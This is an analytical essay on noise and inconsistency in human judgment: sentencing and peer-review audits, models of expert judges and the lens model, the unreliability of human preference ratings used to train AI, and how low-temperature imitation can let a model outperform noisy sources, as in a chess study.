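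In the 208 interviews that Clancy and colleagues analysed, the average prison term was 84 months. Two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years, according to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variance in prison terms. Another 21% arose because some judges were harsher than others across cases, and the remaining 34% because judges reacted differently to particular cases. The judges agreed even less about the other parts of a sentence. The facts of the case explained only 1% of the variance in the length of supervision, while the judge's general tendency explained 55%.

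A real judge would have more than seven facts, and a fuller file might remove some of the disagreement. The sentences given in the interviews were also hypothetical. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), by Uhl and Pickett, partly addresses these objections by using an existing 390-minute exam for early-career judges in Poland as a noise audit. The University of Cambridge reports that Uhl found large differences between the sentences judges chose for identical cases.

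### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds. *Level noise* is variation in how high or low people's judgments are on average, as when one judge is harsher than another whatever the case. *Pattern noise* comes from people's different reactions to particular cases. One judge may be unusually hard on fraud and easy on robbery, while a colleague is the reverse. *Occasion noise* is variation in what the same person would say about the same case at different times. In an article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, Kahneman and colleagues blame it on things like mood, the weather and the time since the last meal. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

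total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise².

In most audits, each person judges each case only once, so the results cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues say they did not measure how much a judge's own answers to the same case would vary. But their 34% cannot all be chance. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent contrasts between groups of cases, and chance alone would spread the 34% evenly across them, at about 2.3 points each. The contrast between robbery and fraud accounted for 11.7 points, and the offender's record accounted for 4.8. Judges evidently disagreed about how much worse robbery is than fraud.

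According to Econlib's review, the book claims that pattern noise is the largest kind of noise in many systems. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback reviewed the evidence on US sentencing guidelines and likewise concluded that judges' differing philosophies were the main source of unjustified disparity before the guidelines. In the 1979 interviews, judges' values, opinions and region together explained about 40% of the variance in their average prison terms. Southern judges and judges who put more weight on keeping offenders off the streets gave longer terms.

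To a defendant who does not choose the judge, level, pattern and occasion noise are all luck. A system that learns from one judge can average out only the occasion noise. The judge's harshness (level noise) and particular dislike of fraud (pattern noise) recur throughout the training data, so the system learns them as systematic errors. A system that learns from many judges can average out level and pattern noise too, provided the judges lean in different directions.

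### Two committees for the same paper

Peer review allows an audit with real cases and real consequences. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

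| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if committees accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had used other reviewers. The second figure is higher because most papers are rejected, and two committees can easily agree on many of those. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers.

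Some of this disagreement is harmless. Committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if such near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. The organisers also showed senior reviewers the other committee's work on a disputed paper. In 48% of their answers, the reviewers said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other one was right. But some disputes arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

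Being more selective would not have made the two committees' choices more consistent. They picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's most prominent slots and had three in common.

The experiment may slightly overstate the noise, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that gave higher scores, which may have made the two committees more likely to disagree.

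*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, a conference similar to NeurIPS, between 2017 and 2025. The same method gives 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, but the experiment there found 26.6%, so the true rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated.

### Why a committee's average is less reliable than it looks

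Cortes and Lawrence also split each 2014 review score into the quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general generosity, and an opinion specific to that reviewer and paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, and their shares of the total can be compared with the sentencing figures.

| Source of variance | Federal judges, prison terms | NeurIPS 2014, review scores |
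|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 45.9% |
| Level noise | 21% | 8.6% |
| Pattern and occasion noise together | 34% | 45.5% |

The resemblance in the first row is partly luck. Clancy and colleagues chose extreme cases, which made the share due to the cases larger than it would have been for a set of similar crimes.

After removing differences in generosity, Cortes and Lawrence attribute half the variance in a reviewer's scores to opinions that other reviewers do not share. They see support for this in the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But a correlation of about 0.50 is what the model predicts for two *single* reviewers. If reviewers' private opinions were independent, the averages of three reviewers should correlate at

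1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75.

The shortfall may arise because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and move their scores closer together. Their agreement would then partly reflect who else was on the committee, and not only the paper's quality. Huang raises the same concern about ICLR scores, which are public only in their final form. In the 2021 experiment, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586.

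### Consistency without correctness

A noise audit estimates σ in the formula b² + σ² but leaves b unknown. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references, and so make identical but bad decisions. They add that if a conference is bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be preferable, since consistent ones would exclude the same kind of paper every time.

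Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later to get some idea of whether the reviewers had been right. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no detectable relation to citations (the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error about as large). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. I would put less weight on the first number than they do, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one variable hardly varies. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, as they acknowledge.

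Papers may not have a single correct ranking. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer did.

### Replacing the expert with a formula

If an expert's judgments contain random error, a formula that captures the expert's usual policy might be more accurate than the expert. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this using ratings by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Hospital diagnoses served as the correct answers.

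For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weights on the 11 MMPI scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The result is a model of the judge. Psychologists call this technique "bootstrapping", which has a different meaning in statistics. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to fit the model, so any ability it had to predict psychosis came from the psychologist's ratings. He then compared the accuracy of the psychologists and their models, measured as the correlation with the diagnosis.

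| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model | 0.43 |
| Five scales added or subtracted with equal weights | 0.44 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

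Goldberg's statistical models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 25 of 29 cases. When he built the models from a tenth of the patient profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons, so their advantage did not depend on testing them on the same patients used to build them.

So an imitator can outperform its source, although the typical gain was only 0.03. The best model beat all 29 psychologists, but nobody could have identified it without the diagnoses. Goldberg tried choosing the psychologist whose ratings were most predictable, and the one who agreed most with the group, and neither method reliably found the best model. These results don't show whether language models can outperform the people they imitate in the same way, because language models can copy far more of a person's behaviour than 11 weights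 can.

### The lens model equation

The lens model is a way to describe judgment that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the expert's judgment from the same cues. The expert's accuracy is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

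- r is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the best linear formula for those judgments. It is high when the expert applies the same weights every time.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the expert weighs the cues in the right proportions.
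- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive when the expert knows something valid that the linear formula leaves out, such as a telling combination of scores.

The equation follows from splitting both the judgment and the outcome into a formula part and a remainder. In linear regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so the judgment and the outcome can correlate only through their formula parts or through their remainders. If judgments and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the remainders have √(1−Rs²) and √(1−Re²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, G for the formula parts and C for the remainders, gives the equation's two terms.

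When the formula replaces the expert, the judgment has no remainder, so Rs becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose an expert has G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.6 and C = 0.05. The first term is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, and the second is 0.05 × 0.714 × 0.8 = 0.029. The expert's accuracy is about 0.41, while the model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Consistency raises the model's accuracy by 0.25, and the loss of valid knowledge lowers it by 0.03. The expert would be as accurate as the model if C were about 0.44.

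Real gains are usually much smaller. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's consistency raised accuracy by 0.072, but losing some of the psychologist's knowledge lowered it by 0.046, so most of the gain disappeared.

The equation also shows why a model did not improve on the psychologists' average rating. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency and raised Rs to 0.89, so the model could remove little more. The model also omitted the knowledge reflected in C, which had risen to 0.13. Goldberg concluded that pooling many experts may generally work better than modelling them, if it is practical to have all of them judge every case.

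Neither method corrects wrong weights. G for the average rating was 0.72. If G had been 1, a linear formula would have reached 0.46 instead of 0.33, a larger improvement than averaging 29 people produced. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about the value of a piece of information, a formula that simulates them will reproduce it.

(Rs is not a pure measure of consistency. An expert who always follows the same complicated rule will have a low Rs if a linear formula fits that rule badly. The model then discards a policy as well as lapses, and whether this helps depends on whether the policy was any good.)

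### The size of the gain

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 works. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. On average, G was 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. Mean accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. Models helped most when the experimenter supplied the cues, when the judges had less expertise, and when the judges had no opportunity to learn during the study.

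Most of these tasks came from laboratories, and many of the judges were novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their analysis to tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded those with feedback. The mean gain over 52 tasks was 0.07, and the model outperformed the judge in 42 of them. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may be no average benefit for the professionals whom developers would most like to imitate.

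Kaufmann and Wittmann argue that such figures are too low because of measurement error in the original studies. For the subset of studies with enough information, they applied corrections from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* and obtained a gain of 0.23. The corrected results no longer show a clear advantage for novices over experts. But these corrections estimate what the results would be with perfect measurement, and anyone replacing an expert with a formula would have to use the measurements available.

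The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one study of temperature and rain forecasts, the gain was zero on all four tasks. In another, clinicians estimated IQ from summaries of the Rorschach inkblot test. The models of their judgments left out something useful and were less accurate than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17.

A model can be more accurate than the person it copies even when it describes reality poorly. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to judge shapes by a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. One participant reached an accuracy of 0.84. A linear model of that participant's answers reached 0.89, even though no linear formula could represent the rule exactly.

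### Equal weights, random weights and real outcomes

The psychologist Robyn Dawes applied the method to a graduate admissions committee. He fitted a formula to its decisions on 111 applicants, using four pieces of information about each. The formula predicted the faculty's later ratings better than the committee did, by 0.06 in Kaufmann and Wittmann's table.

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue should count for or against. On average these did about as well as models of the judges, and equal weights did better still. The formula's success is therefore weak evidence that it had captured the committee's wisdom.

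Weighted sums of correlated cues tend to give similar predictions, even when the weights differ. Suppose two test scores correlate at 0.5. If one formula counts the first score three times as much as the second, and another counts them equally, their predictions correlate at 0.96. If the other formula instead counts the second score three times as much as the first, the correlation is still 0.85. Judges can therefore get a fairly high G without knowing the right weights, so the average of 0.81 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data is only weak evidence that they know them. Much of the expert's contribution may be choosing the cues and deciding whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

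Formulas fitted to real outcomes can be more accurate than models of experts. In Goldberg's data, the regression on diagnoses reached 0.46, against 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist. The simple formula with five equally weighted scales reached 0.44, but it also relied on outcome information, because Goldberg took it from earlier research on which scales distinguish the two diagnoses.

Goldberg proposed modelling the judge only for decisions where outcome data are missing. Where good outcome data exist, he thought experts should look for new cues and leave the weighing to a formula fitted to the outcomes. But without outcomes nobody can calculate G, so a developer could measure how consistently an expert applies a set of weights, and build a model that applies them perfectly, without learning whether the weights are right.

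## Measurements of inconsistency in the ratings used to train AI

People who rate AI answers for training also usually have no outcomes to check their ratings against. If they compare two suggestions for a first date, for example, nobody finds out later which was better. Developers therefore tend to check ratings by measuring how often people agree on them.

### Agreement between people

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. A separate group, whose judgments were not used for training, agreed 77% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summarising text, researchers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

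Later figures vary widely, partly because researchers count ties differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. The fourth person matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only the fourth person or only the majority called the pair equal. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one person saw a difference and the other saw a tie.

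To find out whether a rater is inconsistent, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. They cannot tell from low agreement between raters, because two people with firm and opposite tastes will disagree every time.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like AI answers that draw on stored facts about them, and in October 2026 it measured how consistently participants chose between answers. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they should have known what they wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that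 gap could be chance.

Two different situations would produce a 68% rate of agreement between repeated answers. In the first, people have a preference in every comparison and report it correctly 80% of the time, so two answers match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority would raise accuracy to about 90%. In the second, people have a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and flip a coin in the rest, so two answers match 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of the time. Asking again would not help with the coin flips, because there is no preference to find. Researchers could distinguish these cases by collecting many answers per comparison, but not with only two.

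The researchers used only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model, which left 291 pairs. The model predicted the choices of people it had not learned from 72.8% of the time, nearly the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. A model could exceed that rate, because if people's errors are random, a perfect predictor of their underlying preferences would match about 85% of their answers.

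Some judgments are much more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point. But different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at only 0.45. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from annotators applying different standards, each fairly consistently. Judging similarity may also be easier than deciding which answer is better.

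### Repeated answers in PRISM

Most datasets for training AI contain no repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for accidental repeats in two public datasets that record who gave each rating. It argues that developers should check whether people have preferences about AI answers before deciding how to combine those preferences.

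For the first dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with AI models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the participants.

To find repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers paired prompts from the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences within a person's ratings.

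By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. But a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity cutoff, gives 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%). The higher figure fits better with the typical annotator's rate of conflicting scores on similar pairs, which was 56.4%. Neither figure cleanly measures self-contradiction, because similar prompts can receive different responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those had responses from the same model.

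Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 cases into four categories. The largest, *non-attitudes*, takes its name from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

| Category | Cases | What it means | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The person has no preference to report | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
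| Constructed preference | 14 | The person forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | The AI repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The person has a real view that is still forming | The AI agreed with a political remark | 63, 85 |

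These counts do not show how common each category is in PRISM, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to decide the category.

Some of the PRISM scores that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as judgments made at different times may have been given on the same screen. After the first exchange in a conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short text twice. One of the 44 prompts is "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled." Few people would type that sentence in two separate conversations, so its scores of 91 and 50 probably came from one screen. If so, the person may have felt obliged to score two identical answers differently, or been careless with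 the slider, and the gap doesn't show that an opinion changed over time. Side-by-side scoring cannot fully explain the "Hello" case, because no screen showed three responses from one model.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset covers requests that people might send to an AI, rather than the AI's responses. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests was, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests.

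No two requests were identical, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity cutoff to 0.7. This gave seven pairs of requests and 673 pairs of ratings, of which 35.7% differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, both requests in one pair are about animal cruelty, but one asks for more graphic detail. On these four pairs, 7.9% of the time people rated the milder request as more harmful by more than 15 points.

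The researchers judged the other three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

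About the same share of people gave very different ratings to the two app requests as to the two reactor requests. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. For the app, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as random errors would, but for the reactor the average fell by 15 points, and a larger panel would not remove that difference.

The reactor result looks like a framing effect if the two requests are equivalent, as a single researcher judged them to be. The first wording mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions maximising power output, so some raters may have taken the second for an engineering question. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a follow-up survey with only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings to reworded requests.

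### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13.2 points lower for harm on average, and that inconsistency correlated with average harm ratings at −0.65. There would be no particular reason to expect this if inconsistency were only random error. If this inconsistency is error, it tends to make ratings too lenient, and averaging everyone's ratings will carry that bias into the training data.

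However, the researchers got this result without relying on repeated questions. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance they would expect from a random set of the same person's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistency.

But a person can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. Suppose a strict rater scores five requests on one theme 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient rater gives the same requests 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. The two raters never put a pair of requests in opposite orders. If each also gives zero to five harmless requests, the ratio is below 0.01 for the strict rater and about 0.3 for the lenient one. The strict rater looks more consistent mainly because the scale stops at 100. This effect may explain some of the reported correlation.

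Leniency may also reflect a person's values. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. The researchers treat such disagreement as information about what different people consider harmful. But personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

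Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, but the details suggest a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Of 150 requests, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The 13.2 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

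Even 11% matters if developers use such labels to decide what an AI should refuse. But PluriHarms contains unusually many borderline requests, on which verdicts change easily, and the data don't show which verdicts are right.

### Inattention and other explanations

Carelessness might explain much of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. These replies are only partly convincing, because someone can pass an attention check and lose concentration ten minutes later, and a score of 91 for an AI that only repeated the user's words looks like a lapse in attention.

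Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could handle the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different failures need different treatment. A rating from someone with no opinion contains nothing worth recovering, while a rating that depends on the wording may be informative once the wording is fixed. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these failures are in other datasets. They also did not test whether training on filtered ratings improves a model.

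### Scores and choices

The way people are asked also affects which answer they seem to prefer. Bansal and colleagues collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, direct choices between pairs of the same answers. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs, including cases where only one method produced a tie. Disagreement between people probably explains part of this, since they often differ even when they all make direct choices.

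Some of the difference seems systematic. Annotators gave higher scores to answers that contained a lot of information, but put more weight on accuracy when they compared two answers directly. This is similar in structure to preference reversals, in which people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

Asking people to compare answers instead of scoring them can change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of several answers. When people compared answers directly, the choice-trained model improved the win rate over the original system by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people scored answers one at a time, the choice-trained model improved it by 4 points and the score-trained model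 by 5.

Kirk and colleagues later used scores for PRISM, partly because scores can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. Bansal's results suggest that the converted rankings may differ from those people would have given directly. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring with sliders is more demanding and adds noise to each person's ratings.

### Confident and long answers

People can also agree for the wrong reason, such as an answer's assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers varied how assertive AI answers were and asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of the errors. They gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preference scores.

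The evidence on length is less clear. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not influence the ratings. Bansal and colleagues, however, found no noticeable difference in length between the answers their human annotators chose and those they rejected. (Whether reward models learn a preference for length is a separate question.)

### Relabelling Anthropic's data

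Another way to check old labels is to ask new people to judge the same answers. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, did this with 160 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a widely used public collection of human preferences. Three members of their lab relabelled every comparison and could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad".

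In 25% of cases, a majority voted for the answer that the original annotator had rejected. In another 25%, the majority judged both answers bad, so it agreed with at most half of the original labels. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions. The original annotator had chosen a reply that talked only about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

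The relabellers also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 25% is therefore not a pure measure of mistakes in the original data. Yeh and colleagues traced the comparisons with low agreement to these causes:

| Main cause | Share of low-agreement comparisons |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds, such as how harmful is too harmful | 37% |
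| Different criteria, such as a quick answer or a clarifying question | 29% |
| Subjective questions or missing context | 28% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 4% |
| Clear labelling mistakes | 2% |

Few of these disagreements are plain errors. Someone who wants a quick recommendation and someone who would rather answer questions first can both be right about what suits them. A developer who averages their votes learns which preference is more common among annotators, but not which one the user has. Annotators may also share values but understand the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Asking the same annotators again would not reveal this, because each could give the same answer every time.

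A forced choice causes a different problem. If both answers help a user plan a burglary, the annotator must still pick one, and the dataset records it as preferred. The choice may be close to random, and the label doesn't show that the annotator would have rejected both.

In a separate audit of the HH data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), annotators classified 400 items a second time as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. Agreement between the two rounds had a kappa of 0.50, which implies that the labels matched on roughly 70% of items. The totals barely changed, from 184 to 183 for unhelpful and from 162 to 170 for harmful, because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. A model that learns from individual items would still receive many conflicting labels.

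### Experts judging AI safety research

More expertise does not guarantee more agreement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Their scores agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

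The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To avoid counting agreement that came from persuasion, Baig and colleagues compared each person's revised preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Agreement was 49% across all the revised preferences, so discussion alone did not help. It was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree with the labels on the benchmark's 92 pairs 77% of the time.

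The 77% is therefore a result for unusually clear cases and does not show that experts agree on three-quarters of research decisions. Even the labels they agree on could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement, so the shares are approximate. About 32% of disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or ignorance of earlier work, which more care or information could reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, which experiments could eventually settle. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Those disagreements may have no correct answer, and a model trained on the average score would learn a compromise that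 perhaps none of the researchers would accept.

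## Mathematics and tests of models that imitate noisy people

Raters often contradict themselves and one another. Whether a model trained on their answers is just as unreliable depends partly on how it picks an answer once it has learned what people tend to say. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model that only imitates can outperform every person it learned from, and tested the idea on chess.

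### Why a perfect copy cannot beat its best source

Suppose that several experts answer questions from the same pool, and that for each question the training data contain the answer of one expert picked at random. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. For example, if three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, the model's expected score is 70%. Its expected score therefore can't exceed that of the best expert.

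The result changes under low-temperature sampling, in which a model gives its most probable answers more often than they appear in the training data. Language models usually do this by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the model gives the most probable answer almost every time.

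Take a single expert who knows the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses at random among four options. The right answer has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and each wrong answer has 0.1. A plain copy scores 70%, like the expert. At τ = 0.5 the copy scores 0.49/(0.49 + 3 × 0.01), or 94%, and near zero it scores 100%. One person's data are enough, because the person's errors are scattered while the right answers coincide. (Models of the judge, the formulas that outperformed the psychologists they copied, also gained by removing a person's lapses.)

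Several experts can also make up for one another's ignorance. If three experts each know the answers to a different third of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, each scores 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%. Averaged across the three, the right answer to any question has a probability of 1/2 and each wrong answer has 1/6. A model that imitates all three therefore scores 100% at very low temperature, without being told which expert to trust.

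This works only because the experts guess when they don't know. If the two non-specialists on each question shared the same misconception, that wrong answer would have a probability of 2/3. Each expert and a plain copy would score 33%, but the low-temperature model would get every question wrong.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. Strictly, it is a plurality vote, since the most probable answer wins even if its probability is well below half.

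### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on the moves of human games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300 and a third on players rated up to 1500. They gave the models the games as text, without a board or the rules. To measure each model's strength, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

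At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. A model that samples from their moves will sometimes copy a blunder, while one that plays the most popular move usually won't. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on an average move, and by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

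Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because stronger players' choices vary less. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated one, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Stronger players may share gaps in their understanding, and a vote among them wouldn't correct the resulting mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps.

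That evidence is thin, since it comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames. A simpler explanation might be that a model of this size, playing from text alone, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. The two successful models both stopped at about that level. Training the same model on much stronger players would help distinguish the explanations.

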